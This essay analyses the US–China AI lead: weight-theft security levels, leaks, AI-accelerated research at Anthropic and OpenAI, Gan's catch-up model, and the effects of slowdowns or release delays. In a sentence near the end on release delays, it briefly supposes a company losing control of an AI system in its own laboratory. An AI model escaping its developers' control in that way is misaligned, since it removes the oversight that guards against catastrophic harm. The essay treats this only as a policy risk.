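In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report that ranks protections for model weights by the kind of attacker they should stop. The report identifies 38 types of attack and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

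| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies carrying out standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies carrying out their top-priority operations |

SL5 is much harder to meet than the other security levels because these agencies may have expertise years ahead of anything public. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for meeting it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

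Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It notes that some of their measures go further, including Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network. Lisa Thiergart was less positive in an earlier talk, *Security*, estimating that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' judgements, but they support the AI Futures Project's warning about hackers working for powerful states.

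Reaching SL3 is realistic, since RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce over six to twelve months. Protection against states is less realistic. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and doubted that Anthropic would be ready by the time AI greatly accelerated AI research.

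The companies have also had recent security lapses. Attack Surface AI lists a hacker's reported intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, Anthropic's accidental release of the source code for its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, and an incident the following month in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. The last incident shows that a company's security depends partly on its suppliers, although being able to send requests to a model does not give someone its weights.

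If three American laboratories have equally good models and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. If one laboratory reduces its own risk to 1 per cent, that chance falls only to 20 per cent.

Chinese models may still be behind, despite weak security at the leading labs, because Chinese agencies have not tried hard to steal weights, or have tried and failed. They might also have succeeded and kept the theft secret. A Chinese company that released a stolen model would risk exposing the theft, while an intelligence agency could use one privately for hacking. The measured lead of several months is therefore good evidence that no Chinese company has released a stolen frontier model, but much weaker evidence that nobody in China has one.

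### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A large model's size gives its owner some protection against theft. If a closed model were as large as Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, and its owner limited outgoing data to a megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take 16 days, which would give the owner time to notice. A description of a valuable training method is much smaller and might take less than a second to copy.

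Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They considered it highly feasible for every kind of attacker to exploit people, including careless employees and recruited insiders. These are the opinions of 20 experts and do not measure how often leaks happen.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each employee access only to what the job requires. Basic versions cost little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting methods against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

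Measures like these slow research, which can set the leader back more than the leaks would. In the made-up example, suppose strict secrecy slows Country A's progress by a fifth, from 5 points a month to 4. Country A must then prevent a quarter of Country B's copying to keep its 30-point gap. That is hard to do with measures against espionage, because they don't affect distillation or published papers. Strict secrecy makes more sense for a few especially valuable or dangerous methods than for a whole laboratory.

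### How far theft carried earlier followers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which implies that the lag would otherwise have been five or six years. Espionage didn't save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

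*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, is more sceptical about theft, arguing that weapons have become so complex that even a country with stolen designs struggles to reproduce their performance. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage, and depended on Russian engines for early versions of its own J-20. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together comes from experience.

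The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several technology races in *Superintelligence* (2014) to see how far ahead a leading project might be. The lags between the United States and the Soviet Union varied widely.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
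| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The American lead in AI is well within this range. But some of the shorter lags depend on what counts as matching the leader. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 was less advanced than the American device. The superpowers also had large programmes under way in most of these races, so the lags are weak evidence of how long a late starter would take. China, for example, did not put a person in space until 2003.

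None of these precedents fits model weights well, because stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can copy as often as its chips allow. A stolen bomb design still had to be turned into a bomb. Stealing training methods is closer to the Soviet case, since the thief avoids some failed experiments but still has to train the model. Chipmaking is closer to stealth fighters, since even complete designs would not give China the machines or the manufacturing experience. A single theft could therefore wipe out the American lead in models overnight, but the United States would still have about 16 times as much compute as China to rebuild it.

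## Whether AI-run research would widen the lead

A follower can stay close by copying unless the leader improves faster than the follower can copy. That might happen if the leader's own models did much of its research. Each generation of models would speed up work on the next, and a country with older models and fewer chips would gain less each time. The extreme version is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help.

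Epoch AI thinks that using AI to build better AI could widen the capability gap between the US and China even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. In April 2026, it described the gains from this so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

### How six months can become a bigger gap

AI-run research can widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose the follower is six months behind and the length of the longest task a model can complete doubles every four months. In six months that length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so when the follower's best model can complete a ten-hour task, the leader's can complete a 28-hour one. If AI-run research cuts the doubling time to two months in both countries, the factor rises to 2^(6/2), or 8, and the leader's model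 can complete an 80-hour task when the follower's can complete a ten-hour one.

In this example, the follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's did, only later. If it speeds up less than the leader's did at the same stage, the lead also grows when measured in months. A shortage of chips is the most likely reason the follower's research would speed up less.

### Why chips count twice

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

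pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Research needs labour, human or AI, to produce ideas and code, and compute to run the experiments that test them. Suppose a follower has as many good human researchers as the leader but only a sixteenth of the compute, IFP's estimate for top Chinese laboratories. If the pace of research scales with compute to the power of 0.45, the follower's own research advances at 16^(−0.45), or 29 per cent, of the leader's pace.

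If AI did all the research in both countries, the follower could run only a sixteenth as many AI researchers. It would then be short of labour as well as experiments, and its pace would fall to a sixteenth of the leader's. China's large supply of human talent would no longer make up for its shortage of chips. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the formula leaves out copying and 16 times as many AI researchers may not produce 16 times as many useful ideas.

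The effect on the lead also depends on when AI research is automated. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that near-full automation by the end of 2027 is plausible. IFP cites a simple model by the research organisation METR in which AI can do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. China would still depend heavily on American chips in 2027, but it might be making significant numbers of its own by 2032.

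### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and internal surveys. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

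The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

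METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI* (2026), a Spanish-language report.

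Employees gave much larger figures in informal polls. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, by Greenblatt's formula 12 times the labour would make software progress only about four times as fast, because compute for experiments would not have increased.

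Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, and a claim that its research moves twice as fast may appeal to investors. But METR reached its own conclusions, which surprised its staff because they had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

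### Weaker signs elsewhere

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports rapid growth in what the company's agents can do but a much smaller change in overall progress. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four- to eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29 per cent of the time at building environments for training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46 per cent of short research tasks on their own* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), frontier models have gained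 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's long-run figure of 14.

A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff also suggests a modest speed-up. Staff said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep their coding agents for three months. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing 30 per cent of compute slows research by 15 per cent, and losing 40 per cent of headcount slows it by about 25 per cent. If the staff judged the trade correctly, the agents make research 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

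The table shows the size of a six-month lead in ECI points at different rates of progress, assuming that METR's multiples apply to Epoch AI's scale.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend | Points a year | Gap with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 14 | 7 points |
| OpenAI's internal index | 1.2 | 16.4 | 8 points |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 | 19.6 | 10 points |
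| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 26.6 | 13 points |

The middle rows are probably a better guide to a country's lead than the last row. The American lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it, and part of Anthropic's gain may come from overtaking its American rivals.

IFP notes that as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. But Epoch AI mostly tests models after their release, while METR's higher figure depends on unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi writes that one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

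Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic's research sped up but disputes that AI caused most of the speed-up. If AI made the company's researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and he calculates that the extra compute would reduce AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He infers this extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. If he is right, Chinese laboratories would find the speed-up harder to reproduce, because equally good research agents would give them less than half of it.

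### What could stop the countries diverging

AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, however many a laboratory had. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress with fixed compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter case, in which researchers can't make up for a shortage of other work by coding more. If coding was half of their work before AI, even instant coding could only double their output.

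METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. A shortage of compute for experiments would limit how fast the leader could extend its lead, but it wouldn't help Chinese laboratories catch up, because it would slow them more.

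Diminishing returns could help the follower more than the leader. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the current generation took six months to develop. If each new generation takes twice as much work as the last, the next two take 8 and then 10.7 months. The leader reaches the harder work first, and a follower who stays six months behind is a shrinking fraction of a generation behind. But if each generation takes only 1.25 times as much work as the last, the next two take 5 and then 4.2 months, and a six-month lag soon amounts to more than a generation. According to IFP, fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress.

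Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research. If a Chinese laboratory had only its own models, and these were seven months behind at research tasks, its agents in October would have performed about as well as OpenAI's did in March, with half the success rate OpenAI had in October. The disadvantage may be smaller, because research agents mostly write and run code, and Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding.

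A laboratory with access to released American models can do better still, but heavy use is expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. A laboratory that paid this much for each of 200 researchers over 250 working days would spend $120 million, close to the $141 million that MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

The results of AI-run research can spread even if the models that produced them do not. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A laboratory that is short of chips benefits even more from a method that saves compute, if it can learn the method. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap suggests Anthropic thinks some rivals could follow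 one.

If a follower stole the leader's best research model, the two countries would have equally good automated researchers for a while. But the follower would have far fewer chips to run them on, so if progress from AI-run research depended on compute, the leader would soon start to pull ahead again.

### Keeping the best research models internal

Releasing its best model earns a company money to buy chips but also helps its followers. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could instead keep their most powerful models private or offer them only to selected customers.

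The faster AI improves, the more a company gains by keeping a new model internal. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before releasing it. If abilities double every four months, a six-week delay gives a company's researchers a model about 1.3 times as capable as anything outsiders can use. If abilities double every two months, that factor is 1.6, and a six-month delay would raise it to 8.

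Even a company that releases everything immediately may have an advantage, because it can afford to use its models more than its rivals can. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running models could reinforce each other. In October, the heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI each used agents worth at least $23,000 a day. Few Chinese laboratories could pay list prices for that much use, or spare the chips to run their own models as heavily.

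However, if one American company withheld its best model and a domestic rival sold a slightly weaker one, the rival would get the customers and revenue, and followers would have almost as good a model to learn from. A country therefore gains much less from keeping its best models for internal use if only one of its leading companies does so. IFP adds that a wide gap between internal and public models could give one company a dangerous amount of economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion.

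Safety rules could also reduce the advantage. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies wait nine months before using a new model for research. American laboratories would then be doing their research with models no better than the newest Chinese ones.

### Signs that the loop is separating the countries

If AI-run research were widening the American lead over China, American models' scores on a scale with no maximum should rise faster than before, and Chinese models' scores should not speed up as much about six months later. The limit on chip rentals and the defences against distillation could also widen the lead, but they would do so by slowing China down.

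By the summer of 2026, public scores had not shown AI-run research widening the US lead. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, but China's lag shortened between January and July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. A company can evidently be near or past such a threshold while its country's measured lead is shrinking.

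Scores for unreleased models would give earlier warning, especially if companies reported when each model finished training. METR had this information for one American company, but nobody outside China has it for a Chinese company.

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text, and proposed that developers use it to compare their models. Its figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Researchers could measure the loss of Chinese base models on the same text wherever developers publish the weights. They would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and the comparison would miss everything a model learns in post-training.

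Outsiders could also test how well Chinese models do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and finds that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. If Chinese models trailed by only three months on such tests, AI would probably be speeding up AI research in China too, and the compute to run the models would matter more than their quality. A lag of a year or more would suggest that American laboratories had a research tool their Chinese rivals lacked.

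## How the lead changes when the leader speeds up or slows down

If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they copy a good deal from American ones and would have less to copy. People who want the United States to race often assume instead that China will keep its present pace whatever American companies do. David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months, concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him. If China did keep its pace, a pause of that length would use up the whole lead. Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, according to Hindustan Times. The comparison leaves out China's own research, which would let it keep making progress even if American companies stopped.

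### How Gan models the follower

In Gan's formula for catch-up time, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + δG, which falls as the gap narrows.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + δG a month, which is the same as δ × (G + *a*/δ). The quantity G + *a*/δ therefore shrinks at a constant rate, δ, and it has fallen to *a*/δ by the time the gap reaches zero. Over the whole catch-up it shrinks by a factor of 1 + δG/*a*, which takes this many months:

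T* = ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ

If the leader instead advances at a steady speed, *v*, the gap grows by *v* and shrinks by *a* + δG each month. It settles where these are equal:

G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ

The gap moves toward G*, widening if it is smaller and narrowing if it is larger. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone, G* is negative and the follower eventually overtakes. Once the gap has settled, both countries move at the same speed, so the lead in months is G*/*v*.

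### One example at several speeds

These formulas describe the made-up example of Country A and Country B. The numbers are simpler if one unit equals 5 of the earlier points. Each country then gains 1 unit a month, and Country A is 6 units ahead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, *a* is about 0.20 and δ is about 0.133. The table shows where the gap settles if Country A permanently changes its speed. The figures are illustrative calculations using Gan's formulas and do not come from the paper.

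| Country A's speed | Gap (units) | Lead (months) | Catch-up time if Country A then stopped (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 13.5 | 6.8 | 17 |
| Unchanged | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halved | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Quartered | 0.4 | 1.5 | Under 2 |

Doubling Country A's speed more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lead, because a wider gap gives Country B more to copy. The lead equals (1 − *a*/*v*)/δ, so it always stays below 1/δ, which is 7.5 months in this example, no matter how fast Country A moves.

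The gap takes about five months to move halfway to its new level, and in the meantime the lead in months is misleading. If Country A doubles its speed, its lead at first falls to less than five months, because Country B is copying faster progress while still passing levels that Country A reached at its old speed. The lead takes a year to return to six months. If Country A halves its speed, its lead rises to more than seven months before it falls, and a year later it is still six months. By then, the gap has halved and the catch-up time has dropped from twelve months to about eight.

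If the leader stops completely, its lead in months keeps growing, because this lead measures time rather than ability. It reaches twelve months just before Country B catches up, then drops to zero.

This could help explain why the Chinese lag shortened between January and July 2026, after Anthropic's research had begun to speed up. But in the example, the capability gap widens throughout an acceleration, whereas the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was smaller when Kimi K3 came out in July than in January. An American acceleration is therefore probably not the main reason the lag shortened.

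### What the leader gains by racing

Racing increases Country A's lead more in capability than in time. After a year at double speed, it is 12 units ahead instead of 6, and it could stop for about sixteen months before Country B caught up. A country that wants to outdo its rival's hackers, or to build a long enough lead to pause later, might consider racing worthwhile.

But Country B also speeds up, gaining 18 units that year instead of 12, so defenders in both countries have less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

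Gan's formula may also overstate how well copying keeps up. For the gap to settle at 13.5 units, Country B must copy 1.8 units a month instead of 0.8, which would take more chips and staff. If Country B could never copy more than 0.8 units a month, Country A would pull away by one unit a month, and its lead would eventually grow by about six months a year. Racing would then work much as its supporters hope. China's severe chip shortage makes such a limit plausible, though nobody has measured it.

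### How much the result depends on copying

In the full version of Gan's model, where research speeds up as AI improves, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, which Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the American lead and China's catch-up time.

In the simpler version, the share of a follower's progress that comes from copying depends only on the ratio of catch-up time to lead. The share is 94 per cent if the follower would need three times as long as the lead to catch up, 80 per cent if it would need twice as long, and 58 per cent if it would need one and a half times as long. With a six-month lead, the share therefore falls from 80 to 58 per cent if the catch-up time is judged to be nine months rather than twelve.

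Estimates of compute suggest that the follower may need less than twelve months to catch up. Gan's figures imply that the follower's own research progresses as if the follower had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, but IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 would give top Chinese laboratories about 6 per cent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, their own research would be nearly twice as fast as in the main scenario. In the closest case Gan tests, copying supplies 61 per cent of the follower's progress and catching up takes 9.1 months.

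In every row of the next table, Country B starts six months behind and both countries are moving at the same speed.

| Share of Country B's progress that it copies | If Country A stops | If Country A halves its speed | If Country A doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level after 6 months | Level after 12 months | Lead grows without limit |
| 58% | Level after 9 months | Lead settles at 1.7 months | Lead settles at 8.1 months |
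| 80% | Level after 12 months | Lead settles at 4.5 months | Lead settles at 6.8 months |

The more the follower copies from the leading country, the less the leader gains by racing and the less it loses by slowing down. Someone who thinks China does little more than copy American AI therefore has a weak case for racing to stay ahead of China.

tilmanr and Schaeffer reached a similar conclusion in their post of 1 December 2026. They argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, and that the number of months China is behind today doesn't answer this. They would like American companies to pace themselves even without a Chinese agreement, so they want to know whether rivals could catch up in the meantime.

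tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into homegrown and American-derived parts, which doesn't quite match Gan's division into own research and copying. They count smuggled chips as American-derived, but those chips would keep working if American research stopped, so in Gan's formula they contribute to *a*, which doesn't shrink as the gap closes. A government planning to slow down would need to deal with smuggling separately. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to fix.

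### Slowing down by limiting inputs

ChinaTalk examined two ways the United States might slow AI in December 2026. In one scenario, the government limits what companies can use to develop AI, for example by capping compute for research or restricting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

Compute has diminishing returns. Under Gan's square-root rule, halving research compute slows research by 29 per cent. In the example with 80 per cent copying, the lead then settles at about 5.4 months. Cutting compute by three quarters halves research speed and leaves a lead of 4.5 months.

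The leader loses its place if it slows down too much. Once the follower has caught up, it has nothing left to copy, so the leader stays ahead only if it does research at least as fast as the follower does by itself. In Gan's main scenario, the leader can do this with 1.7 per cent of its normal research compute. If Chinese laboratories are equally skilled and use the same share of their chips for research, the leader would need 6 per cent under IFP's compute ratio, or 11 per cent under the national ratio of about 9 to 1 that Parrack uses. It would need 29 per cent under Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart.

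Some proposals are safe under some of these estimates but not others. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares would leave about 5 per cent of compute for capability research, a tenth of the 50 per cent in Gan's full-speed case. That is enough to keep the lead by Gan's figure and IFP's, but too little by either of Parrack's. Under a similar rule in Gan's simulation, the follower always stays at least 4.5 months' catch-up time behind. But in the simpler example with 58 per cent copying, cutting research compute to a tenth would let Country B catch up after about 20 months.

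Parrack argues that slowing down might delay the leader less than these calculations suggest, because rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Careful work might have prevented some of these, though a company could slow down and still have accidents.

### When to slow down

The timing of a slowdown also affects the lead. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, but in Gan's simulations, the second half of the progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes only about 3 of the 18 months at full speed. If the leader slows down during that half, a follower that keeps racing has time to catch up while both countries have very dangerous systems.

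Gan compares several rules on the assumption that the follower never slows down.

| Rule for the leader | Shortest catch-up time along the way (months) | Chance of catastrophe from either country |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 9.9 | 80% |
| Fixed shares of compute | 4.5 | 41% |
| Research only with older models | 3.9 | 87% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 1.5 | 97% |

The cap on risk and the rule on older models both make the leader's own development safer, but they raise the total danger by giving the follower time. The probabilities are illustrative and assume that the danger ends when either country finishes. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent with fixed shares and at least 97 per cent with the others.

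Gan keeps each rule fixed, while the AI Futures Project would relax the cap on risk if China accelerated. Relaxing the cap would protect the lead better but would increase risk at the most dangerous stage.

### Delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Chinese laboratories then have older models to learn from. If following the American companies closely is worth about six months to these laboratories, and the companies hold their models for an extra six months, the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk thinks the longer testing would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

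The effect is larger in the example with 80 per cent copying. Suppose Country A starts releasing every model six months later than before, and Country B can copy only released models. Country A then releases no new models for six months, and Country B closes the gap with Country A's best public model from 6 units to about 1.9. The two countries would look nearly level in public rankings, but Country A's internal models would be 7.9 units ahead. When releases resume, Country B gradually falls back to six months behind Country A's public models, which leaves it twelve months behind the internal ones.

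The true lead would grow less if Country B could also learn from sources other than released models. If half its copying relied on those sources, such as conversations with researchers, the lead would settle at nine months instead of twelve.

A government could combine a release delay with limits on inputs, as ChinaTalk suggests. In the example, halving Country A's speed reduces its lead to 4.5 months, but adding a six-month release delay raises it to 10.5 months if all copying depends on releases. Country A's lead would then be longer than before it slowed down, although its advantage in capability would be slightly smaller.

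Delaying releases would leave American companies selling older models, and for a while customers could get a Chinese model that was almost as good. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. Delays also would not slow the development of internal models, so they would do little to reduce the risk of a company losing control of a system in its own laboratory.

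### Why a long pause becomes less stable

If both countries paused AI research but kept adding chips, the gap between them would stay the same. However, the later a follower broke the pause, the faster it could catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it waited until month 12, and 5.7 months if it waited until month 24, so the leader would have about half as long to notice and respond.

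Inspections would have to become more intensive to make up for this. Gan estimates how long an agreement could last before the necessary inspections cost a country more than it gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months, but if compute doubled every three months, it would happen after only 10.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends the main example to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values that each government places on safety and power.

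A leader that falls behind during a pause can regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years while the follower secretly advances and overtakes it. The leader still reaches the final level of AI first, less than four months after it restarts, because it has accumulated far more compute and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The pause would be a disaster for the leader only if the follower could do something decisive while it was ahead.

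### How the follower might respond

All these calculations assume that the follower's own research follows a fixed path. If the Chinese government saw a chance to overtake, it could raise *a* by buying more chips or pooling those it has. Under the square-root rule, doubling a project's research speed takes four times as much compute, which China could provide by merging four laboratories of equal size. If Country B doubled its own research speed, it would catch up with a stopped leader in about eight months instead of twelve. If Country A were moving at half speed, the same doubling would shrink its lead to 1.5 months instead of 4.5.

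China seems more likely to lose compute than gain it in the near future. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled ones a further fifth. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Chinese companies might find new places to rent chips, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could let in H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Domestic production is still difficult. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

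Even losing every rented and smuggled chip would lengthen China's catch-up time only modestly. Under the square-root rule, that loss would slow China's own research by about a quarter. In Gan's simulation, a cut of that size raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9.

Chinese laboratories may also learn to depend less on American ones, though that may not be easy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. American companies have therefore given their rivals a sense of direction as well as data and methods. If the Americans stopped, Chinese laboratories would have to choose their own direction, and their progress might slow by more than Gan's formula implies.

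During an American slowdown, Chinese laboratories might get better at original research with practice. ByteDance has already barred its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, and Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret cutting off their rivals. New research habits take time to develop, so this risk is greater in a slowdown lasting years than in one lasting months. China might also slow down for its own safety, which the AI Futures Project considers possible even without a formal agreement.

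### If a withheld model leaks

A release delay protects the lead only if the unreleased models stay secret. Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight.

If American companies race before they can protect their models from a foreign state, that state could steal a much more capable model than if the companies had gone slowly. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that going slowly while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead over China than racing would, once AI becomes superhuman.
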